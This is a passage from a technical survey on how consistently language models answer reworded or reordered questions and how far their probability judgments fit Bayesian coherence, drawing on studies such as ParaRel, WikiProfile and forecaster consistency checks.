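A high consistency score doesn't require any knowledge. A rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time. But consistency and knowledge did tend to occur together. When at least one wording produced the right answer, BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 65.2% of pairs, compared with 48.1% when none did.

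Larger models are only slightly more consistent. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA models on a cleaned-up version of ParaRel in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023). Consistency rose from 67% with 7 billion weights to 71% with 65 billion, about one point per doubling in size, with diminishing returns.

Giving a model relevant text to read helped far more. Atlas, which looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, reached 74% with only 330 million weights. It scored 60% without the passages, but it had not been trained to answer without them. As with reversal, models handle a fact more coherently when it appears in the text they are given than when they have to recall it.

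Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the test. Hagström and colleagues point out that a model could give someone's birthplace as Glasgow under one wording and Scotland under another, and ParaRel would count the answers as inconsistent. Awkward patterns such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" also affected every model's consistency.

### How many errors depend on wording

A model that gets 80% of a test right may be unable to solve the other 20% of the problems, or it may be able to solve nearly all of them but fail on some because of how they are phrased. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) devised a measure that distinguishes these cases.

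For each problem, let $\theta$ be the share of its wordings that the model gets right. If someone picks two wordings of the same problem at random, the probability that the model is right on both or wrong on both is

$$P_C = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] + \mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^2] = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems. The same quantity appears when one splits up the variance in correctness. Writing $R$ for whether an answer is right (1) or wrong (0),

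$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{from wording}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{from differences between problems}}.$$

Three imaginary models with 80% accuracy show how much the measure can vary:

| Results on 100 problems | $P_C$ | Share of variance from wording |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right in every wording, 20 wrong in every wording | 1.00 | 0% |
| 70 always right, 10 always wrong, 20 right in half their wordings | 0.90 | 31% |
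| Every problem right in 80% of its wordings | 0.68 | 100% |

The model in the middle row makes half its errors on problems that it can solve when someone phrases them differently.

The lowest possible $P_C$ depends on accuracy. It is 0.68 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.905 for one that is right 95% of the time, so a high score is weaker evidence of consistency for a more accurate model. Srikanth and colleagues tested models on 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. They found that pre-training greatly improved consistency but fine-tuning did not. None of the models combined high accuracy with high consistency.

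### Recent models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. A language model paraphrased them, and automatic checks removed any paraphrase that seemed to change the meaning or shared too many words with the original. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed 92 to 98% of the time that both versions had the same meaning.

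The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which a model's result on the original wording differs from its most common result across all the wordings. For GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, the figures were:

| Benchmark | Right, original wording | Right, by majority of wordings | Mismatch rate | Any disagreement among wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
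| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changes, even though one result in seven does. The highest mismatch rates, just above 23%, came from very small models. One of them, Qwen-3 1.7B, answered 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly both in the original wording and by majority, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

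On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues sorted responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so giving a wrong answer to one wording and declining to answer another also counts as a mismatch. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, but it was right on just 1.1% of the original questions and 0.6% by majority, so at most 1.7 points of the mismatch can involve a right answer. Nearly all the rest must be questions on which the model sometimes gave a wrong answer and sometimes gave none.

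Models that failed on a question's original wording often answered correctly under at least one other wording. In some cases, counting these successes added about 30 percentage points to a model's score. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign of knowledge that the model has but can't reliably retrieve. Some of the gain may be luck, though, because more wordings mean more chances to guess. A model that guesses independently, with a 20% chance of being right each time, has a 67% chance of getting at least one of five wordings right.

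They also had models write their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven models tested this way gave more right answers, but mostly because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its share of wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. Only GPT-4.1 improved noticeably (from 39.4% to 41.8%) without giving many more wrong answers.

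In the Qwen 3 family, larger models had lower mismatch rates, and so did models that wrote out long reasoning before answering, though reasoning did not eliminate mismatches. Part of the improvement follows from higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right can rarely change its answer.

Newer commercial models differ a good deal in how much rewording lowers their accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured the drop on six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most harmful of several kinds of paraphrase. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal thinking. Typing errors and odd spacing lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. A language model wrote these paraphrases too, and Romanou and colleagues note that its standardised wording may have made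 some questions easier.

Paraphrases designed to cause errors have much larger effects. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that another model would get them wrong, then tried its paraphrases on questions that each tested model had answered correctly. On one set of simple questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so 26.0% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the figures were 38.1% and 50.3%. These figures are closer to a worst case than to what ordinary users would see. They are also inflated by starting from questions the model got right, because some of those answers were lucky and the model might have gotten the original question wrong if asked again.

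### Equal accuracy with different answers

Calderon and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In WikiProfile, questions about each fact come in two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia sentence and one more natural. They compared the two wordings in 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models, with and without thinking, on four types of question. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant effect of wording.

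The two results are compatible. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings:

| | Right in wording two | Wrong in wording two |
|---|---|---|
| Right in wording one | 50 | 12 |
| Wrong in wording one | 12 | 26 |

The model scores 62% with both wordings, yet its result changes on 24% of the questions. Calderon and colleagues compared the overall distribution of scores for each wording, which stays the same if a model's new errors are matched by an equal number of new correct answers. Faghih and colleagues compared results question by question, so they could detect these changes.

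If models could reach a fact only through wording like that of the training text, questions close to the Wikipedia sentence should have had a clear advantage, but they did not. On the same benchmark, models did score lower on reverse questions. Changing the direction of a question lowers a model's score on average, while rewording it mostly changes which questions the model gets right. Inconsistency between wordings is therefore not simply a milder form of the reversal curse.

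### Repeating the same question

Models can also change their answers even when the question stays the same. A model that answers every question correctly with probability 0.86, regardless of wording, will be right on one of two attempts and wrong on the other $2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 24\%$ of the time. This is the same rate as in the table above, so that rate can occur without any sensitivity to wording.

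*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to sampling from the variance due to differences between questions. Adding wording, with $q$ for the question and $w$ for its wording, gives three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid q]\big)}_{\text{question}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[R \mid q, w])\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q,w}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid q, w)\big]}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

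A study that tests each wording once can't distinguish the last two parts. Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt could account for up to half the variance in a model's correctness, but they acknowledge that their results have this limitation and treat such figures as upper bounds.

Faghih and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by removing chance from the choice of each token, but this doesn't guarantee identical output in practice. *RCCM* (2026) describes a check in which researchers gave two small models the same prompts again at temperature zero, with the random seed and software version fixed. Of the 960 new responses, 230 matched the earlier text exactly, and 78 (8%) changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The cause is not clear from the records. The rate probably differs between systems, so it would be wrong to subtract 8% from other studies' results, but it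 is large enough to matter when a model's mismatch rate is 3 or 5%.

A better design repeats the unchanged question and uses the disagreement among its answers as a baseline. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) does this with a model that searches a collection of documents before answering. When researchers repeated a question with the same collection, the answers agreed in meaning 89.1% of the time. When they changed the collection, agreement fell to 78.9%. About half of the 21.1% disagreement would therefore have occurred without any change. The experiment varied the documents rather than the wording, but the same comparison would work for paraphrases.

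How much the prompt matters compared with chance also depends on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the output, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 11%. For fluency, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. The prompts differed in their instructions and not just their wording, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of paraphrasing.

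### Order of answer options

Rearranging the options in a multiple-choice question does not change the right answer or the wording, so there is little doubt that the two versions mean the same thing.

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. They rotated the four options (heat, light, solar and electrical) so that each one appeared in every position. The model answered "A" every time, so it was right only when "heat" was option A.

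In the three rotations the model got wrong, it gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and gave nearly all of the rest to whichever option was in position A. The model evidently associated radiators with heat, but its preference for A was slightly stronger.

A model may favour the letter "A" because the letter is common in text, or it may favour whichever option comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that moving the right answer between positions can't separate these causes, because the letter and the position change together. In that study, some models avoided option D. Their answers changed when the right answer moved, but their average score over all four positions was very close to their score in the ordinary test, where right answers were spread about evenly among the letters.

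The effect of option order can be small in a current commercial model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose among five actions in crisis scenarios and shuffled the options independently in every run. If order had no influence, each position would receive 20% of the answers. In the scenarios about escalation, Claude chose the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 runs and each of the others in 18.8 to 20.0%. With so many runs, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. These combined percentages could understate the influence of order, because a preference for the first option in some scenarios and for the last in others would partly cancel out.

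Weaker models show much larger effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, found that reversing the answer scale shifted a small model's average responses by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models also differ in which answer position they favor. Among older models, *SCOPE* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first option and Gemini 1.5 Pro the last.

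### Order of premises

Reordering the premises of a reasoning problem does not change what follows from them. But Xinyun Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did best when the premises came in the order the reasoning uses them. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), they found that other orders lowered performance by more than 30%.

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, used problems in which nothing but the order can matter. A problem might list four rules,

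$$F(3) = 7, \quad G(7) = -2, \quad F(5) = 9, \quad G(9) = 4,$$

and ask for $G(F(3))$. The answer is −2 however one arranges the rules, and the rules that start from 5 are only distractions.

The order can still affect how a left-to-right model processes the rules, because its representation of each rule can draw only on earlier text. If $F(3) = 7$ comes first, the model can use it when representing $G(7) = -2$. In the reverse order, it has to connect the two rules later. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a remedy that lets every part of the problem statement attend to every other part, much as masked training does for reversal. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train models on the same problems with the premises rearranged.

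Tao gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion weights 100 problems in 50 different orders and examined the models' activations before they answered. In the models that solved more problems, the activations for different orders were more sharply separated. The rank correlation between accuracy and this separation was 0.86 in the simplest setting and 0.62 in problems with three steps, though the second result was inconclusive once Tao allowed for model size.

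Consistent answers therefore don't require identical internal representations. Tao's result is a correlation across models, some of which are related, so it doesn't show that tracking the order improves reasoning. The measure may also pick up superficial traces of position.

Changing the order of premises can help one model and hurt another. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests with general statements that allow exceptions. In one type of problem, putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the tested models less likely to commit fallacies that people also commit. Reversal often has the same effect on people.

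None of Tao's models was trained specifically to think at length before answering. Thinking should help with this kind of problem, because a model can restate the premises in a useful order before drawing a conclusion. It is unclear how much thinking helps the strongest reasoning models.

### Order of survey questions

In surveys, earlier questions can change how people interpret later ones. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was honest, compared with 57% when asked about him after Gore. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. A model that predicts what people would say should reproduce some of these order effects, so an order effect in a model isn't necessarily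 a departure from human behaviour.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared the effect of question order with the variation between repeated runs. Gemini answered a questionnaire about media use as 1,144 simulated Korean respondents. Across three runs with the questions in their usual order, the results for any question differed by at most 2.8 percentage points. Putting the questions in random order significantly shifted the results for five questions. Four of these shifts, including those for use of generative AI and social networks, were larger than 2.8 points. The fifth, for use of the metaverse, was within the variation seen between repeated runs.

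The repeats make this stronger evidence than a single comparison of two orders. It doesn't show whether Gemini was more sensitive to order than real respondents, because that would require asking people the same questions in both orders. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) came closer with an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing. It reports that question order affected the results for all four open models tested, with no detectable effect among people, but the researchers did not directly test whether the models were more sensitive than people.

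Human order effects also follow a pattern that could help in judging models. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the proportion of people who gave opposite answers to the two questions was almost the same in both orders, 22.1% and 22.5%. Other researchers found roughly the same pattern in 72 datasets, most from national surveys. Kang tried to test Qwen3-4B for this pattern by using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" in place of the proportions of people who gave each answer. For 17 of 18 question pairs, the probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they showed almost nothing about a spread of opinion. Changing which label stood for which answer also altered several results. A model's yes-or-no probabilities therefore can't stand in for a range of human opinions without checks like these.

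Order effects still occur in current commercial systems, including Claude and Gemini, two families of models that can think before answering. The results for these models don't show how much thinking reduces the effects.

### What the changes say about belief

A model's answer might change with wording or order because the model retrieves facts unreliably, responds to differences in implied meaning, or has no settled belief about the answer. Each explanation leads to different expectations about how the model will behave.

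If retrieval is unreliable, models should be more consistent about facts they know, and anything that helps recall should also make them more consistent. Both predictions held in these studies. BERT-large was more consistent on facts for which it could produce the right answer at all, Atlas was more consistent when it had passages to read, and the Qwen 3 models were more consistent when they reasoned first. If a model knows an answer well, most wordings should also produce it, so a majority vote should correct occasional errors. This happened on GSM8K, where GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from an average of 89.7% across wordings to 93.6% with a majority vote.

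The majority vote helped much less with obscure facts. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 37.4% on average and 38.4% by majority, and GPT-4o did slightly worse by majority than on average. When these models' results varied, the right answer was in the minority about as often as in the majority, which is closer to what we would expect from a model with no settled belief. The small models that sometimes answered an obscure question wrongly and sometimes declined to answer it also fit this pattern better, since they probably had no fact to retrieve. A model with no settled belief should also vary its answers when the wording stays the same, which is another reason to ask the identical question several times.

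Implied meaning can explain some changes, especially in surveys, where one question provides context for the next. Changes caused by implied meaning should tend to go in the same direction across models, and they should be rare when the question leaves nothing to interpret. But the preferred position of an answer varies from one model to another, and the letter beside "heat" has no bearing on a question about a radiator. In a test of yes-or-no questions, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, answered nearly the same way however a question was rephrased, while Llama 3.1 was often split almost evenly between yes and no. If the rephrasings had differed in meaning, the stronger models should have been at least as likely to change their answers.

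A change of wording affects a Bayesian predictor only if it carries evidence. Uncertainty doesn't justify a changed answer, because the predictor would be equally uncertain under every equivalent wording. But a changed answer can make a model's departure from this standard look larger than it is. If two answers have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, moving one percentage point from the first to the second changes the output of a model that always gives the more probable answer. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell this from a shift of fifty points.

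## Direct tests of Bayesian coherence

Several groups have checked whether models' probabilities fit together as a Bayesian predictor's would, rather than looking only at the models' answers. Some of the tests cover coherence over strings, and others cover coherence over claims.

### One text read in two directions

A model can learn to predict text from left to right or from right to left. By the product rule, an ideal model of either kind gives a text the same probability. Suppose a tiny language has only three texts, each two words long:

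| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| red wine | 0.4 |
| red brick | 0.2 |
| white wine | 0.4 |

For "red wine", the left-to-right model first predicts "red" with probability 0.6, then "wine" after "red" with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The right-to-left model first predicts "wine" with probability 0.8, then "red" before "wine" with probability 0.4/0.8, or 1/2. The products are equal:

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.4.$$

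The loss on individual tokens can differ greatly between forward and backward reading, even though the total is the same. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives the example of a language made up of the 81 products of two single digits, such as 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forward, an ideal model has a loss of 2.2 nats on the 3, 2.2 on the 4 and zero on the answer, which the factors determine. Reading backward, it has a loss of 1.91 nats on the final 2, 1.10 on the 1, 1.39 on the 4 and zero on the 3, for the same total of 4.4 nats.

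Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that a text has the same probability whatever order its tokens are predicted in. Each conditional probability is the probability of the tokens so far divided by the probability of those tokens without the newest one. Multiplying these ratios cancels everything except the probability of the whole text. The factorization account of the reversal curse starts from the same fact.

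The equality holds even when language looks different in each direction. "Wine red" never occurs in the tiny language, yet the two models assign the same probability to "red wine". *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) defines a measure of how easy it is to tell ordinary text from reversed text. The paper argues that this measure is above zero for human languages, but that the lowest achievable loss is the same in both directions.

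### The gap in trained models

In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text or the previous one. Guessing backward seemed much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models from scratch on the same web text, one on the text as written and one on the text with its tokens in reverse order. The backward models usually had a slightly higher loss. The table shows the difference for models of different sizes, each with a context window of 256 tokens.

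| Weights | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The forward models also did better in the six other languages in the main experiments, including Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese. The gap grew with longer context windows. It also appeared in older kinds of network, at least in their larger versions.

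The lowest achievable loss is the same in both directions, so the whole gap comes from the backward model matching the true distribution of text less closely. The gap is a small percentage of the loss, but it adds up over a passage. For the largest English models, it was 0.022 nats per token, or about 5.6 nats over 255 tokens, so the forward model typically gave a passage about 270 times the probability that the backward model did.

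The gap grew with model size over this range, even though both models should approach the same ideal as they improve. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some predictions are much harder to compute in one direction than in the other. To illustrate this, they trained models on strings that give two prime numbers below 100,000 and then their product. An ideal model would have a loss of 17.6 nats per string in either direction. The forward model had a loss of 22.2 nats because it learned to multiply imperfectly. The backward model had a loss of about 30 nats because it had to recognise products of two primes and then factor them. Reading a product gave it less than one bit of information about the larger factor.

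Luo and colleagues think that earlier comparisons, including the one by Papadopoulos and colleagues, broke the conditions of the theorem. Some left out the marker that opens a text. Without it, a forward model never has to predict the first token and a backward model never has to predict the last, so their totals cover different tokens. Papadopoulos and colleagues included the marker, but Luo and colleagues fault them for retraining the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, on reversed text. The retraining was only an extra check, though, and the gap stayed the same. Luo and colleagues also object that the prime-number test reverses a logical task rather than a string of tokens. But by Papadopoulos and colleagues' description, the two models read the same strings in opposite directions, which is what the theorem requires.

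The stricter experiment by Luo and colleagues found the same kind of gap. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using three model sizes, three token orders and three random starting points. Across 9,413 test passages, the forward and backward models' perplexities (a measure that rises with average loss) correlated at 0.995. The forward models still did consistently better, by 0.19 standard deviations in the smallest models and 0.67 in the largest.

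The third order was a fixed scrambling of the token positions, and models trained on it did worse by more than two standard deviations at every size. Luo and colleagues attribute this to attention, because the forward and backward models attended most to nearby and very distant tokens, while scrambling separates words that belong together. So real models come close to the theorem's prediction for the two natural orders but not for arbitrary ones.

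### Why agreement between directions says little about reversal

A forward model and a backward model could agree perfectly on the probability of a sentence even if both have the reversal curse. For example, when trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'," a forward model learns to predict the film from the name, and a backward model learns to predict the name from the film. Both can give the sentence the same high probability, although neither has learned to make the other's prediction.

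These experiments therefore concern strings. The gap shows that the order of prediction affects what a network learns from the same text, although the order would make no difference to a Bayesian predictor with unlimited computing power. The size of the gap isn't evidence about whether a model has a single record of who directed the film.

*CONTESTS* (2024) applies a similar test within a single model. If a sentence has two missing words, the pair should have the same probability whichever word is filled in first. Masked models came closer to this as they grew, although their training doesn't guarantee that their predictions fit one joint distribution. In autoregressive models, the discrepancies increased with size. This is consistent with their coherence over strings, because a left-to-right model needs a different prompt for each order.

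### Asking models for probabilities

The most direct way to test a model's coherence is to ask it how probable various claims are. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately about each event and about combinations, such as both happening or at least one happening.

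They then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero under the rules of probability. Two examples are

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0,$$

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ but not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

None of the models was coherent, though the larger model in each family came closer. Their errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, like the first, averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra plus sign, like the second, came out too high, and sums with two extra came out about twice as high as those with one.

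This is what happens if something pulls every judgment toward 0.5. Suppose a judge starts from coherent probabilities but reports $0.8p + 0.1$ in place of each probability $p$. If the chance of rain is 0.6, the chance of cold without rain is 0.2 and the chance of either rain or cold is 0.8, the judge reports 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74. The second sum then gives

$$0.58 + 0.26 - 0.74 = 0.10.$$

Each plus sign adds an unwanted 0.1 and each minus sign removes one, so the errors cancel only when the signs balance.

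Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, which psychologists first proposed for people. The judge imagines $N$ instances of the event in question and combines the results with a prior of strength $\beta$ centred on 0.5. The average judgment is then

$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,p + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

Setting $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the judge in the example. On this account, incoherence is a by-product of Bayesian inference, because the judge applies a sensible prior to each question separately. A fully coherent predictor would instead have one prior over all the events together.

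Zhu and Griffiths also suggest that next-token training itself produces this kind of inference, but there is little evidence for this. They acknowledge that an account in which random noise distorts each judgment fits their data equally well. A language model might also show the human pattern because it has learned from people's judgments.

An incoherent judge whose estimates are pulled toward 0.5 can still pass the two most obvious tests of coherence. The judge in the example reports $0.8p + 0.1$ for a claim and $0.8(1 - p) + 0.1$ for its negation, which always sum to 1. The judge would also, on average, rate a conjunction below each of its parts. More complicated combinations are needed to expose the incoherence.

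### Betting against a forecaster

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether the probabilities that models gave for future events followed ten consistency rules. They took some questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and generated others from news articles. For each rule, they built 500 sets of logically related questions and asked each question separately.

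To measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks a rule, they calculated how much money a gambler could be sure of making by betting against it. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. In the kind of betting market they used, a trader who moves a price earns the logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome minus the logarithm of the old one. By moving the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, the trader earns about 0.01 whether or not the claim turns out to be true. The guaranteed profit for a claim with probability $p$ and a negation with probability $q$ is

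$$-2 \log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right),$$

which is zero only if $p + q = 1$. The measure treats errors near certainty as more serious. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a profit of nearly 0.06.

Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as a violation if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01. The table gives the violation rates for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

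| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded claim keeps its probability | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is no more probable than its consequences | 27% | 18% |
| "P and Q" fits the probabilities of P and of Q | 24% | 23% |
| P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |
| P equals its average over Q being true or false | 47% | 45% |

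The fifth rule is the product rule applied to claims instead of tokens. An autoregressive model's token probabilities satisfy the product rule automatically, but o1-mini's answers about events in the world violated it in roughly half of these cases.

The lower rates for conjunctions and consequences do not mean that the model handled them better. If P has a probability of 0.5 and Q has 0.4, any answer from 0 to 0.4 is acceptable for "P and Q", while the answer for "not P" has to be close to 0.5. Random errors are therefore much more likely to break the negation rule.

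Random error may explain much of the failure on negation as well, since the model broke the negation rule about as often as the paraphrase rule and so had little extra trouble with the word "not". Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster's answers to the same question vary between runs, and their threshold allows for some of this variation. But a change from 0.5 to 0.6 still counts as a violation, so without a baseline from repeated questions, violation rates can't distinguish unstable answers from contradictory beliefs.

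Models that broke fewer rules tended to make more accurate forecasts. The correlation was strongest for the product rule, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The number of forecasters was small, and better models may be better at both following the rules and forecasting.

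Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. They had GPT-4o-mini answer several related questions, then replaced its forecasts with the nearest set that obeyed a chosen rule. The corrected forecasts broke that rule less often, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate. A forecaster can satisfy the negation and paraphrase rules by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues expect that obeying many different rules at once would be hard without a consistent world model, and o1-mini did not come close to doing so.

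### Reading claims from next-word probabilities

The probabilities a model writes down may differ from those it uses to predict text. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied the probabilities used for prediction in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They tested twelve pre-trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, on short statements such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog".

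A word's next-word probability differs from the probability that the resulting sentence is true. After "A computer is not an", one small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because many other words would also fit. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiplied each word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations, and treated the result as the probability that the word is an acceptable continuation.

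For the negation test, the same word should be acceptable after "A Golden Retriever is a" or after "A Golden Retriever is not a", but not both. If the two rescaled probabilities are $a$ and $b$ and one treats them as independent, the probability that exactly one holds is

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A model passes if this is above one half, which happens only when one probability is above one half and the other is below. Models of all sizes passed on 16 to 23% of the items. If the two probabilities had fallen above or below one half at random, the models would have passed on about 50%. So the models usually treated the word as acceptable in both sentences or in neither.

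Some of these failures are probably real contradictions, where a model continues a sentence the same way with or without "not". Others may reflect what people write. "A computer is not an airplane" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so a good predictor of text should give it a low probability.

The same problem affects the most surprising result, that larger models did worse at implication. If a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal, so "mammal" should be at least as acceptable as "dog". The smallest Gemma model passed this test on 79.7% of items and the largest on 45.2%. The broader word was the more probable one 64.7% of the time in the smallest model and 30.1% of the time in the largest.

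People who finish the sentence "A Golden Retriever is a" are more likely to write "dog" than "mammal", and larger models are better at predicting what people write. This probably explains the result, rather than any failure by the larger models to represent Golden Retrievers as mammals. The rescaling can't correct for people's preference for "dog", because both words follow the same opening and so keep their order. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their test infers coherence over claims from the probabilities of strings, and the result shows how difficult that is.

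### Learning from examples in a prompt

The evidence for Bayesian behaviour is stronger for what models learn from their prompts. Given a few worked examples, a language model can often carry on with a new case without any change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. In symbols, with $c$ ranging over concepts,

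$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

For example, the pairs "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" fit the concepts "capital" and "largest city" equally well. Adding "Australia, Canberra" rules out "largest city", because Sydney is larger. Given "Turkey" next, a Bayesian predictor should then favour Ankara over Istanbul.

Ordinary documents could teach a model to infer the subject of a text, because they tend to keep to one subject and a model that works it out from the first few sentences can predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues tested this idea on a small set of artificial documents, each generated from a hidden concept. After training on these documents, both transformers and an older kind of network learned from examples in the prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with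 the first Bayesian account of in-context learning. It also describes several later accounts, including one in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function they had not been trained on.

### The martingale test

A Bayesian predictor's probabilities can change with new evidence, but the average change it predicts is zero. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times and tails once in four tosses. A predictor that started with every bias equally likely now gives heads on the next toss a probability of $(3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3$.

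Next, the predictor imagines the fifth toss without seeing it. With probability 2/3 the imagined toss is heads, and the probability of heads on the sixth toss rises to 5/7. With probability 1/3 it is tails, and the probability falls to 4/7. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

exactly what it was before. Imagining a toss provides no evidence about the coin, so it leaves the prediction unchanged on average. This is the martingale property. In general, after observing $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the predictor must give an outcome the same probability on the next toss as on any later one:

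$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

Now suppose a language model also starts at 2/3, but moves to 0.80 after generating heads and to 0.60 after generating tails. Its average probability of heads then rises to about 0.73, even though the only new input is its own output.

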